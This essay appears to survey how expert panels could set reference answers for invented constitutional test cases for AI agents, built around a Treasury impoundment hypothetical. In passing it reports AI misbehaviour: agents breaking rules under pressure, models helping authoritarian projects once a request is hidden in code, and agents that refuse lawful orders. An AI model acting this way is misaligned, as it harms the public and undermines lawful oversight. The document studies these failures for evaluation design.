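# Using expert panels to set the answers to new constitutional test cases for AI

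## What a constitutional test item is and why it needs a panel

A constitutional test for an AI system is a set of invented legal cases that testers use to find out whether the system will keep within a country's constitution. No court has ruled on these cases, so there is no official answer to mark the system against. Testers have to get the answers from a panel of constitutional scholars, practising lawyers and judges, and they treat an answer as correct if enough of the panel agree on it. So far, this method is mostly a proposal.

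Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders an AI agent that runs payments at the US Treasury to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, or set aside by law for a stated purpose. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions through a computer, such as sending payments, as well as answering questions.) Is the order constitutional? Article I of the US Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation, and Article II requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. One lawyer could argue from these clauses that the president has to spend what Congress directs. Another could reply that the Article I clause restricts paying money out, not withholding it, and that an emergency widens the president's powers.

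The invented facts are the *hypothetical*. An *item* consists of the hypothetical, a question about it, and the permitted answers (here, say, "constitutional" and "unconstitutional"). The *panel* is the group of experts whose answers the testers combine into a *reference answer*. The reference answers to all the items form the *answer key*. If nearly all the law professors on a panel think the Treasury order is unconstitutional, the reference answer is "unconstitutional", and an AI system that answers "constitutional" loses the point.

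### Why anyone would test for this

The demand for such tests comes mostly from legal scholars who work on what they call law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders, including orders that breach core parts of constitutional law. A human official who breaks the law for a superior risks prosecution and sometimes a civil suit, and the scholars worry that an agent built only to serve its principal would face no such risk. They also worry that loyal software would make coups easier, because a leader seizing power would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse.

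In one of their examples, a warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by having the prisoner's medicine stopped, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right. But if the warden is an AI agent and the state has strong immunity from suit, the prisoner has nobody to sue.

Because remedies after the fact are weak here, O'Keefe and colleagues want government agents to reach a minimum score on an evaluation before deployment. Scholars who met at Cambridge in 2025 disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider project of designing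 AI systems to operate in line with legal rules, principles and methods. They also suggest testing before deployment, with certification for high-risk uses. If a pass mark decides what a government may deploy, a wrong reference answer could let a lawless agent into the Treasury or keep a sound one out.

### Knowing the law and keeping to it

A system can know constitutional law and still violate it. Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal capability, which is how well a system performs legal tasks, from whether it complies with the law while doing other tasks. They find that current evaluations mostly measure capability. The Treasury item can be written to test either one. In a knowledge version, the system reads the facts and says whether the order is constitutional. In a conduct version, the system controls the payments and receives the order, and the testers observe what it does with the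 money.

Evidence from more ordinary rules suggests that a model can know a rule and still often break it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve language models as procurement chatbots for a company and put them under various kinds of pressure. Financial incentives and managers' demands each produced large compliance failures across the twelve, and writing the rule into the model's standing instructions was not enough on its own to prevent them. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect websites' bans on automated copying, agents given neutral instructions complied less than 5 per cent of the time. Some of those failures may have been unknowing, since an agent that never opens a site's terms can break them without realising. The procurement result is better evidence here because the models had been given the rule. Neither experiment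 involved a constitution, and a model might treat a president's order quite differently from a purchasing manager's. Still, a good score on the knowledge version of the Treasury item would be weak grounds for trusting an agent with the payments.

A conduct test also needs lawful orders. If it contained only unlawful ones, an agent that refused every presidential instruction would get full marks, even though it would be useless at an agency such as the Treasury. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) proposes a compliance benchmark that would measure whether a system detects and refuses unlawful requests, whether it keeps refusing under adversarial pressure, and how often it refuses lawful requests. The panel therefore has to identify the orders an agent should carry out as well as the ones it should refuse.

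The word "constitution" has a second meaning in AI. Anthropic uses it for the document that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, and OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. Private companies write these documents, with little public input or scrutiny according to Kolt and colleagues, who see the public legitimacy of lawmaking as the main reason to look to law instead. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a value document of their own and tested them with ConstitutionEval, a set of multiple-choice questions in which one of four options complies with the document. Researchers who wrote the document themselves can settle a doubtful item by saying what they meant or by amending the text, but someone writing a Treasury item can't do either with the US Constitution.

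### Why the cases are new, and what that costs

Testers would not need a panel if they used decided cases, because a body with the authority to answer them has already done so. Several recent benchmarks use such cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has models predict how a US Supreme Court justice answered the key legal question in a case, and the answer is on record. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, uses decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court, though the task is to recognise which method of interpretation a sentence uses.

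The drawback is that developers train language models on large collections of case law, so a model that answers correctly about a famous decision may be recalling it. Public tests have the same problem. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *There is no free benchmark* that once test data is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident, and the scores may then reflect memorisation. A newly written case avoids this until somebody publishes it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law when given harmless-looking requests, keeps part of its material private partly for this reason.

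Decided cases also cover only the disputes that somebody took to court. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a judge in a form the judge could rule on. A US president can still issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and that office might well conclude that the Treasury order is lawful. But a test of whether an agent would resist an unlawful presidential order can hardly rely on the president's own lawyers for its correct answers.

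Using invented cases instead of decided ones protects the test against memorised answers, but it leaves the testers without an official answer. The Lawfare proceedings list both leakage into training data and the subjectivity of answers among the things to check in any AI benchmark, and invented cases reduce leakage but make the answers more subjective. Asking one expert would be cheap, but nobody could then tell the law from that expert's opinion of it. With a panel, the testers can at least see whether other experts read the case the same way.

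A drafter first writes the hypothetical and the question. The testers send the item to the panel, and each expert answers separately. The testers then apply an *agreement threshold*, the share of the panel that must give the same answer for it to become the reference answer. With a panel of twenty and a threshold of 75 per cent, sixteen votes for "unconstitutional" would settle the Treasury item, but twelve would fall short and leave it a *disputed item*. The drafter may rewrite a disputed item, or the experts may look at a summary of the group's answers and vote again. If they still disagree, the testers either drop the item or keep it and score it in some other way. The share of drafted items that pass validation and enter the test is the *retention rate*. The AI system then answers the items, and the testers compare its answers with the key.

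### The nearest existing tests

The published test closest in subject is in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, in which Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models. They took 2,100 questions from an existing safety suite and wrote 203 new ones about the Chinese Constitution, drawing on the expertise of constitutional law scholars. Of the new questions, 90 test factual knowledge, 90 test understanding of legal provisions, and 23 are scenarios. Only the scenarios resemble the Treasury item.

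Three experts also checked the scoring by independently labelling a sample of 249 questions from the whole test for compliance and refusal. The team treated the majority label as correct when it measured its automated judges. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.610, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable, but they were classifying responses under China's content rules, so the result doesn't show whether constitutional scholars would agree on what the Constitution requires in any of the 23 scenarios. The Chinese test also differs in purpose, because it checks whether a model's text stays within what the state permits, while the Treasury item checks whether an agent will hold the state to its own law.

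One part of the study bears directly on the gap between compliant output and applied law. Cui and colleagues gave ten models the full text of the Constitution, told them to ground their answers in it, and had another model judge whether each response applied the relevant principles to the situation. A bare refusal did not count as applying them. GPT-5.1 scored 100 per cent on this measure and 95.7 per cent on ordinary compliance. DeepSeek-7B, a much smaller model, scored 86.4 per cent on compliance but only 30 per cent on applying the text. A tester who looked only at compliance would greatly overestimate how well that model could apply the Constitution.

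*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that also has a constitutional part, though a smaller one. Of its 1,042 expert-validated items in ten areas of law, 134 are constitutional: 39 multiple-choice questions, 86 questions that call for a short written answer, and 9 open problems. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions. A legal assistant screened them, a specialist evaluator reviewed those that remained, and the two together gave final approval. The benchmark tests legal knowledge. The best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on the written answers.

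Its reviewers discarded 42 of the 1,084 questions they received and kept 96 per cent, after editing 93 per cent of the approved items at least once. Only three specialist evaluators covered the ten areas of law. Administrative and procedural law had two evaluators each, and constitutional law had one. Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that they did no independent double coding and have no agreement statistic. With a single specialist per item, disagreement between specialists could not show up, so the 96 per cent retention rate is little evidence of how many constitutional items a panel would have disputed.

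*CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions across jurisdictions, comes closer to a panel. Two legally trained reviewers examined each item independently. The team resolved disagreements by checking the official legal sources, and revised or excluded ambiguous items. This works because the sources can settle the disagreement. Two scholars who disagree about the Treasury order have probably already read the same clauses, so checking them again may not settle it.

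Other tests examine how models behave around political power, but without the constitutional law. For *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), Andrew Hall asked leading models to help with authoritarian projects. Some refused direct requests, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts his material into 96 requests under headings such as military coup, election manipulation and democratic erosion. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests that would shift power. The models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from another individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society. Models evidently respond to something about the scale of a power grab, but PowerBench cannot show whether they respond to its legality, because it omits by design the means by which the user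 would gain power. The Treasury case is entirely about the means, since Congress and the president both have lawful power over public money and the dispute is about whether this particular way of using it is allowed.

As of early December 2026, no published AI test appears to poll a politically mixed panel of experts on new constitutional hypotheticals and report how far they agreed on each item. Most of what is known about how such a panel might behave comes from experiments on judges, surveys of legal experts, consensus methods in medicine and the statistics of rater agreement.

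## Writing the case and the question put to the experts

Before the panel can vote on the Treasury order, the drafter has to decide what to ask. At least four similar-sounding questions are plausible, and a law professor could answer them as follows without contradicting herself.

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order constitutional? | No | Congress decides what to spend, and the president has to carry that out. |
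| What would the present Supreme Court hold? | The government would win. | The justices would probably find that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. |
| Is the order so clearly unlawful that no reasonable lawyer would defend it? | No | She has read competent defences of similar orders and thinks they are mistaken. |
| What should the AI agent do? | Keep paying and alert a government lawyer. | Software should not cut off money on a disputed theory. |

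An AI system that shared all of an expert's views could still be marked wrong if it misread a question about constitutionality as a request to predict how the Court would rule.

Small changes of wording can greatly change experts' answers. Martínez and Tobia (2023), in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, asked American law professors whether capital punishment is ever morally permissible, and whether it is ever legally permissible, anywhere in the United States. While 22.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards "morally permissible", 56.5 per cent did so for "legally permissible". Yet 37.8 per cent rejected or leaned against "legally permissible", even though the Supreme Court has long upheld the death penalty. They were probably giving their own view of what the law allows, while some of their colleagues described current doctrine.

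### Four questions about one order

A prediction of how a court will rule can differ from a judgement about what is legal, as a recent fight over federal spending shows. In 2025 President Trump cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid with a "pocket rescission", which means asking Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress can act. A trial judge, Amir Ali, held that the president could not decide to leave the money unspent. The Supreme Court let the cancellation stand. According to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026), it held that the plaintiffs probably could not sue and never decided whether the tactic was legal. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless called the ruling a tacit approval of the strategy. Two weeks before the ruling, David Super, a Georgetown law professor, told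 Roll Call that the legal theory depended on words that were not in the statute, but that the justices could rule for the government on procedural grounds (*White House rescission strategy worries some GOP appropriators*, 2025).

Lawsuits over government policy often don't produce a Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution. *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports one count of more than 160 lawsuits over the administration's spending policies, of which only three had reached the Court. The Court handled all three on its emergency docket, where it often rules without full briefing or argument. In one, over teacher-training grants, five justices sided with the government because they thought the claims belonged in a different court. A drafter who wants experts to predict a constitutional ruling therefore has to add "assume that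 the Court decides whether the order is constitutional", and should also name the date, since the justices change.

The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked the American public how the Supreme Court *should* rule on the president's power to impose tariffs, which is a request for a judgement. Changing "should" to "will" would make it a request for a forecast.

If the test included only orders that no reasonable lawyer would defend, it would cover the cases in which refusal is least controversial. Military law similarly requires soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. But a reasonable lawyer might defend the Treasury order. *"Pocket Rescissions" Are Illegal*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, found no support for the tactic in law, while *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, called it legal and constitutional. An expert who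 thinks the tactic plainly illegal may still admit that a reasonable lawyer could defend it. If she denies that, her answer depends on whom she considers reasonable, and her politics could easily influence that judgment.

Flagrant cases may also be too easy for the AI systems. *The Law-Following AI Framework* describes an experiment in which eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, received 322 prompts that openly sought violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. A test of such cases would do little to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

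Asking what the AI agent should do brings in matters outside constitutional law. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the answer depend on constitutionality, since they want government AI agents to refuse unconstitutional orders. But Kolt and colleagues point out that laws written for people may not settle what software should do. Many of those laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. Developers also set their own standards. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", but that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic deploys to the Department of Defense. An order can be lawful and still illegitimate in this sense, so a panel that judged legitimacy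 might produce a different answer key.

In the Treasury case, "refuse" is ambiguous because the order is to withhold money. If payments go out only when the agent releases them, an agent that refuses to do anything still carries out the president's order. If the money expires on 30 September, waiting for legal advice may have the same effect as obeying. The drafter has to state what happens if the agent does nothing, and to offer specific actions as the permitted answers: release the payments, hold them, or hold them and alert a named official.

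### Original meaning, precedent and present-day meaning

Asking only whether the order is constitutional leaves the expert to choose how to read the Constitution. Someone who follows original meaning would ask what the founding generation understood by the president's duty to execute the laws, and perhaps whether early presidents left appropriated money unspent. Someone who follows precedent would look for the nearest ruling, which may be *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), in which the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the president cancel individual spending items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, likens pocket rescissions to the items cancelled under that statute, while the administration replies that the money lapses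 by operation of law, without any repeal. An expert who looks to present-day meaning might care more about how far Congress now relies on its control of money to check the president.

Many experts use more than one method. Professors could accept several in Martínez and Tobia's survey, and 70.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards living constitutionalism, in which the Constitution's meaning adapts to new circumstances. The figure was 61.0 per cent for common law constitutionalism, which builds on past decisions, and 17.3 per cent for originalism. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gave judges, lawyers and law professors only two choices in the survey behind its *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026). It calls those who said the Supreme Court should follow the Constitution's original meaning *legal conservatives*, and those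 who chose its meaning in current times *legal liberals*. Of the experts who answered, 86.3 per cent chose current meaning, but only 248 of the 327 answered, according to Bright Line Watch's *Wave 28 legal expert background descriptives*. Some of the other 79 may have stopped the survey early, and some may have disliked the choice.

A drafter can leave the method of interpretation unspecified. If the panel still agrees, the reference answer is more robust because it does not depend on one school of interpretation. Naming a method might bring more agreement, but the reference answer then reflects only that method, and the drafter has to describe the method fairly.

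Telling experts which interpretive method to use is harder than it sounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two AI models available in 2024, whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional. With no method named, both models answered yes. When a short instruction told them to decide as originalists, both answered no. When a longer instruction explained that original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then turn to precedent and moral reasoning, both answered yes again. The models also reversed themselves in every case when they were given standard counterarguments, so their answers are poor evidence of how human experts would respond. But both instructions are recognisable accounts of originalism, and a panel of originalists could split over which to apply.

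Coan and Surden also told the models to use the law as it stood on 1 June 2022. Test items need a date like this because the law can change. The Supreme Court overruled its abortion precedents later that month, and an undated item asking for current abortion law would then have had the wrong reference answer.

### Stating the facts

As first written, the Treasury hypothetical leaves out too many facts to send to a panel. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* page explains that the Act lets the president "impound", or withhold, appropriated funds in certain circumstances. For example, a president who formally asks Congress to cancel the money need not spend it for 45 days. The drafter therefore has to state whether the president sent a request, when the money expires, whether the order delays the payments or ends them, and which emergency power the president relies on. The hypothetical should also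 quote the appropriation, since "shall spend" and "may spend" lead to different arguments.

Leaving out one of these facts can make experts who agree about the law appear to disagree. Suppose all twenty experts on a panel think that the president may withhold the money only during the 45 days after he sends Congress a request. The hypothetical doesn't mention a request. Nine experts assume that he sent one and vote "lawful", and eleven assume that he did not and vote "unlawful". With a threshold of 75 per cent, the testers record the item as disputed, even though the experts all agree about the law. If the hypothetical had said whether he sent a request, the vote would have been unanimous. Experts who disagree about the law can also give the same answer because they have assumed different facts.

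A drafter can also supply too much information. A hypothetical that includes the sentence "the emergency statute does not authorise the withholding" already answers part of the question. It is safer to quote the invented statute and let the experts interpret it. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes spending law as having its own "somewhat baroque" rules of statutory interpretation, so a specialist in spending law should check the invented text.

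The question also needs to distinguish "unlawful" from "unconstitutional". In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his powers under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. An expert who is sure that the Treasury order breaks the Impoundment Control Act might still answer "constitutional", and the testers would be wrong to take that as approval.

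Pilot testing can catch many of these faults before the item reaches the panel. The drafter gives the item to a few lawyers who will not sit on the panel, has them think aloud as they answer (survey researchers call this cognitive interviewing), and asks each what further fact would change their answer. If two out of five mention notice to Congress, the drafter adds a sentence about it. Drafters should expect a lot of rewriting. Reviewers of the Colombian benchmark edited nearly every question they approved, even though most of those questions were about settled law.

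### Removing names and swapping parties

Drafters also leave out real presidents and parties, so that the experts judge the order rather than the politician. The Bright Line Watch survey gives some support for this. Its experts rated the rule of law from 0 to 100 in the United States and in three unnamed, hypothetical countries. Legal conservatives and legal liberals rated the United States very differently, but their ratings of the hypothetical countries did not measurably differ. With only 34 legal conservatives, the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest gap. The hypothetical countries also came with detailed descriptions of their courts, prosecutors and police, whereas the experts had to rely on their own knowledge of the United States, so the agreement may be due as much to the stated facts as to the missing names.

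Even if a case leaves out names, an expert who reads about "a president" withholding appropriated money will probably think of Trump. In September 2026 he used a pocket rescission again to cancel nearly $1 billion, and *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some lawmakers in both parties called the tactic illegal.

To test whether party affects the experts' answers, testers can write two versions of an item that differ only in the parties involved. In one, a Republican president withholds the money over the objections of a Democratic Congress, and in the other the parties are reversed. The testers assign each expert one version at random, because anyone who saw both would spot the purpose and answer consistently. If far more experts answer "unconstitutional" for one version, they are responding to party, since the law and the facts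 are the same. Researchers have tried similar identity swaps on judges. Changing the spending programme, for example from refugee services to immigration detention, is riskier because different statutes may govern the two.

With a small panel, one pair of items is weak evidence of bias. If every expert had a 70 per cent chance of voting "unconstitutional" whatever the president's party, two groups of ten would differ by two votes or more nearly half the time. Testers would have to pool results from many pairs to distinguish bias from chance.

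### What the experts may answer

The simplest format offers two answers, "constitutional" and "unconstitutional". Testers can count the votes easily and mark the AI system's answers by machine. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) write in *Building GenAI Benchmarks* that most legal benchmarks use multiple choice or classification for this reason, but that the format misses two essential parts of legal reasoning: identifying the relevant principle and applying it to the facts. The two-answer format also forces experts to vote even if they think there is no right answer. Most of the professors in Martínez and Tobia's survey accepted or leaned towards the view that hard constitutional cases are always indeterminate.

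Martínez and Tobia gave their professors nine possible responses. Four ranged from "accept" to "reject", and the other five were "it depends", "question unclear", "no fact of the matter", "insufficient knowledge" and "other". Only 0.4 per cent chose one of the other five when asked whether deterrence should be a goal of criminal punishment, but 24.7 per cent did when asked about pluralism as a theory of constitutional interpretation. If many experts choose such responses in a pilot, the drafter should review the item. On a constitutional test, an expert who chooses "depends on missing facts" should have to name the fact, because otherwise the option becomes an easy way to avoid a hard case.

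Confidence ratings add information that a vote leaves out. Fifteen experts who vote "unconstitutional" and are 95 per cent sure support a reference answer better than fifteen who are 55 per cent sure. The testers have to specify whether experts are rating their confidence in their own reading or in their colleagues' agreement, because an expert may be quite certain of her reading and equally certain that half her colleagues would reject it.

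A nine-point scale records the direction and strength of an expert's opinion in one number. Medical panels often rate a treatment from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means inappropriate, 4 to 6 means uncertain, and 7 to 9 means appropriate. A legal version could run from "clearly constitutional" to "clearly unconstitutional". However, an expert might answer 5 because the arguments are evenly balanced, because a fact is missing, or because they have no idea. The testers must also choose where "unconstitutional" begins. If all twenty experts answer 6, moving that cutoff from 6 to 7 changes the result from a unanimous vote for "unconstitutional" to no votes for it.

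Written reasons reveal the most, including the facts an expert assumed, but they are expensive. Guha and colleagues note that lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour. If twenty experts each spent fifteen minutes on each of 100 items, the 500 hours of work would cost $500,000 at that rate, though academics might accept much less. Reasons would also let testers score an AI system on its explanation, as Guha and colleagues suggest for questions on which competent lawyers disagree. Somebody would then have to mark the explanations, and Guha and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI markers tended to favour longer answers and answers from their own underlying model. A sensible compromise might be a two-way vote with a box for noting missing facts, a confidence rating and a couple of sentences of reasons.

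### When the reasons and the result conflict

Testers may want to put the experts' reasons to a vote as well, so that the answer key covers reasoning as well as outcome. In work on courts with several judges, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed that majority votes on the reasons can contradict the majority vote on the outcome, which they called the doctrinal paradox.

Suppose the Treasury order is unlawful only if two propositions are both true. P is that the spending statute leaves the president no discretion. Q is that his emergency power does not override the statute. Three experts vote:

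| | P: no discretion | Q: no emergency override | Is the order unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two propositions that together make the order unlawful, but a majority also finds the order lawful, even though each expert's own answers are consistent.

If the testers use the popular answers in the bottom row as the answer key and give one point per column, an AI system can earn all three points only by contradicting itself. A system that reasons exactly like A, B or C would get two.

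The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group answers on linked propositions like these if it must accept any consistent set of individual views, treat all the experts alike, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

A high agreement threshold helps because it allows some propositions to go unanswered. With twenty experts and a threshold of 75 per cent, P and Q each need at least fifteen votes. If both reach that number, at least ten experts accept both propositions, so at most ten can find the order lawful, which is too few for a reference answer. The key would then contain two agreed reasons and a disputed result, which is awkward but not contradictory. With a third necessary proposition, the key can contradict itself again. If five experts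 reject P, five others reject Q and another five reject the third, each proposition still has fifteen votes, but fifteen experts find the order lawful.

Real courts run into a similar problem. The Regulatory Review describes a 2025 case about National Institutes of Health research grants in which the Supreme Court split 4-1-4. The Court let the government's grant terminations stand for the time being, but not the policy directives behind them. Only Justice Barrett favoured that combination, which became the Court's decision because a different group of four justices agreed with her on each half.

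Testers can set the answer in three ways. They can hold votes on P and Q only and derive the result, which makes the order unlawful even though two of the three experts reject that conclusion. They can hold a vote on the result only, which makes the order lawful but leaves the reasoning unscored. Or they can keep "lawful" as the result and give credit for any consistent reasoning that an expert used to reach it, so that a system could deny either P or Q. The last option seems the fairest to the experts, though someone has to read their explanations. It also avoids assuming that P and Q are the only issues, which is the drafter's reading of the law and may be rejected by some of the panel. Testers should choose the rule before they see any votes, because in this case it determines whether the answer is "lawful" or "unlawful".

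## Who sits on the panel and how politics divides it

The testers can send the finished Treasury item to constitutional scholars, practising lawyers or judges. A scholar who writes about the separation of powers will know the arguments, and if she has tenure she can give an unpopular answer without losing her job. But she may never have seen how an agency pays out money. A lawyer who used to work at the Treasury would know that, though she may now have clients with a stake in the answer. A firm suing over frozen grants won't want a partner on record saying the freeze was lawful. Judges have the most practice at choosing between two respectable arguments, but few see many disputes about federal spending.

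These jobs also don't guarantee that someone knows the relevant law. In February and March 2026, Bright Line Watch and the Safeguarding Democracy Project at UCLA Law surveyed federal judges, elite lawyers and professors at highly ranked law schools about the rule of law. Of the 151 professors who gave their main field, 26 (17 per cent) named constitutional law and 5 administrative law, according to the Bright Line Watch background tables. Only 11 of 99 lawyers practised mainly constitutional or civil rights law, and 12 of the 13 judges who described their position sat on trial courts. Most members of a panel drawn from this group would answer outside their own field.

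The professions also differed in how far they trusted the government. Courts traditionally presume that officials act lawfully and in good faith unless clear evidence shows otherwise. When Bright Line Watch asked whether the federal government still deserved that presumption, 41 per cent of the judges said yes, compared with 24 per cent of the lawyers and 17 per cent of the professors. This difference could easily affect answers to the Treasury item, because an expert who extends the presumption is more likely to accept the president's word that there is an emergency.

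### What sitting judges may say

Judges would give an answer key the most authority, but they are the least free to answer. The Code of Conduct for United States Judges, which covers federal judges below the Supreme Court, tells them not to comment publicly on the merits of a matter pending or impending in any court, except in scholarly presentations given for legal education. Many states follow the American Bar Association's model code, which also tells judges not to make commitments on issues likely to come before them if those commitments would compromise their impartiality. Federal law requires judges to withdraw from a case if people might reasonably question their impartiality.

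The Treasury item resembles a current dispute, since President Trump has used pocket rescissions to cancel money that Congress approved. If a judge's vote on the item became public and a similar case then reached her court, one side could ask her to recuse herself. Bright Line Watch avoided this kind of problem by not asking judges whether particular prosecutions, such as that of former FBI director James Comey, were politically motivated.

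Anonymous voting helps, but if the testers publish the panel's names and report a unanimous vote, everyone knows how each judge voted.

Judges answer hypothetical cases that are far enough from current litigation, and researchers have run experiments on thousands of judges. This restriction is awkward for a constitutional test, because the hypotheticals that matter most resemble real disputes. Fully retired judges are an obvious alternative because they no longer hear cases, although some may be out of touch with recent law.

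Some experts may also be afraid to answer. In the survey, 47 per cent of judges were concerned about harassment if they ruled against the federal government, and 31 per cent of elite lawyers were concerned about legal sanctions, such as prosecution or a fine, if they took legal action against it. Experts with these worries might decline to join a panel that publishes its members' names, or join but answer cautiously.

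### Who answers the invitation

Bright Line Watch invited more than 12,000 legal experts, and 327 responded. The last column below gives the number of legal conservatives among those who said how the Supreme Court should read the Constitution.

| Group | Invited | Responded | Response rate | Legal conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 1,435 | 21 | 1.5% | 2 of 12 |
| Elite lawyers | 6,466 | 113 | 1.7% | 17 of 94 |
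| Law professors | 4,253 | 193 | 4.5% | 15 of 142 |

With response rates this low, the people who answered may be quite different from those who didn't. Someone alarmed by the state of the courts has more reason to fill in a survey about the rule of law. Bright Line Watch collected no identifying data, so that experts would feel safe taking part, and therefore could not check how closely its sample resembled the professions. It is mildly reassuring that the judges in its 2026 survey answered much like those in an earlier New York Times survey. In October 2025 the Times asked 65 federal judges whether the Supreme Court was making appropriate use of its emergency docket, and 72 per cent said no. In the 2026 survey 65 per cent of judges said no, a difference well within what chance could produce.

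Testers can probably get a higher response rate than 1.5 per cent. Martínez and Tobia emailed 3,246 professors at fifty leading law schools in 2021, and 17.1 per cent took part, though their survey was mostly about legal theory, a less delicate subject than the conduct of a sitting president. Meeting judges in person also seems to work. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) recruited 253 state judges for *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, about 200 of them at judicial conferences and the rest through online continuing-education lectures. One of the researchers was an Ohio judge, and three other judges helped arrange the recruitment.

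But a higher response rate wouldn't necessarily produce a politically mixed panel. Among the professors who answered Martínez and Tobia, 81 per cent of those at the top twenty schools called themselves liberal to some degree and 6.5 per cent conservative. At the next thirty schools the figures were 72 and 12 per cent. Theirs was a different kind of survey with a much higher response rate than the 2026 one, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due only to Trump's critics being more willing to respond. If testers picked twenty professors at random from a pool like that of the 2026 survey, they could expect about two legal conservatives, and about one time in nine they would get none.

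Political and legal conservatism often go together, but they are different. In the 2021 survey, conservative professors were much more likely than liberal ones to accept originalism, but the correlation of 0.505 means that politics accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their views of it. Around 88 professors accepted originalism or leaned towards it, and only 57 in the whole sample called themselves conservative, so at least a third of the originalists did not. Among the judges in the 2026 survey, Republican presidents had nominated 6 of the 13 who answered that question, yet only 2 of 12 chose original meaning. Testers who promise a "balanced" panel therefore have to say whether they are balancing politics or legal philosophy.

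### Where the two camps disagree

Legal conservatives and legal liberals rated the three hypothetical countries in the Bright Line Watch survey similarly but disagreed about which one the United States most resembled. Legal conservatives placed it closest to the country with a strong rule of law, while legal liberals placed it closest to the one where the rule of law was partly compromised. Legal liberals saw a decline in Trump's first term, some recovery under Biden and a larger decline since. Legal conservatives saw only one significant drop, between 2017 and 2024.

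The hypothetical countries were easier to rate than the Treasury order, so the experts' greater agreement about them does not show that experts split only when real politicians are involved. In the strong country, the courts are independent, prosecutors are free from political direction and officials obey the law, and in the weak one nearly everything has gone wrong. The Treasury order is harder because some of its features favour the president and others favour Congress.

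The camps also disagreed about some fairly abstract principles. When asked what was essential to the rule of law, 76 per cent of legal liberals but only 18 per cent of legal conservatives chose the government's protection of unpopular speech. For equal legal and political rights, the figures were 78 and 26 per cent. Fifty-three per cent of legal liberals and no legal conservatives said it was essential that lower courts be able to limit the executive effectively. Experts could think a principle important without calling it essential. None of these questions mentions Trump or either party, so leaving the names out of a hypothetical would not remove such differences.

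The two camps also agreed on some points about the United States. Majorities of both said Congress was failing to limit the executive, and their confidence in the lower federal courts did not measurably differ. Three-quarters of legal conservatives and nearly all legal liberals said the Trump administration was using the Justice Department against its enemies to a significant degree. Legal conservatives also disagreed among themselves. One, a former US attorney, blamed the threat to the rule of law on "Trump and his minions", while another, a law professor, thought the Biden administration had probably been the greatest threat in American history.

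### What experiments on judges found

The best evidence that legal training can restrain political bias comes from Kahan and colleagues. They gave two short cases, each involving an ambiguous statute, to 253 judges, more than 200 lawyers, at least 250 law students and 800 members of the public. The researchers changed who the parties were, which had no bearing on the legal question, and looked at whether people changed their answers to suit their own values.

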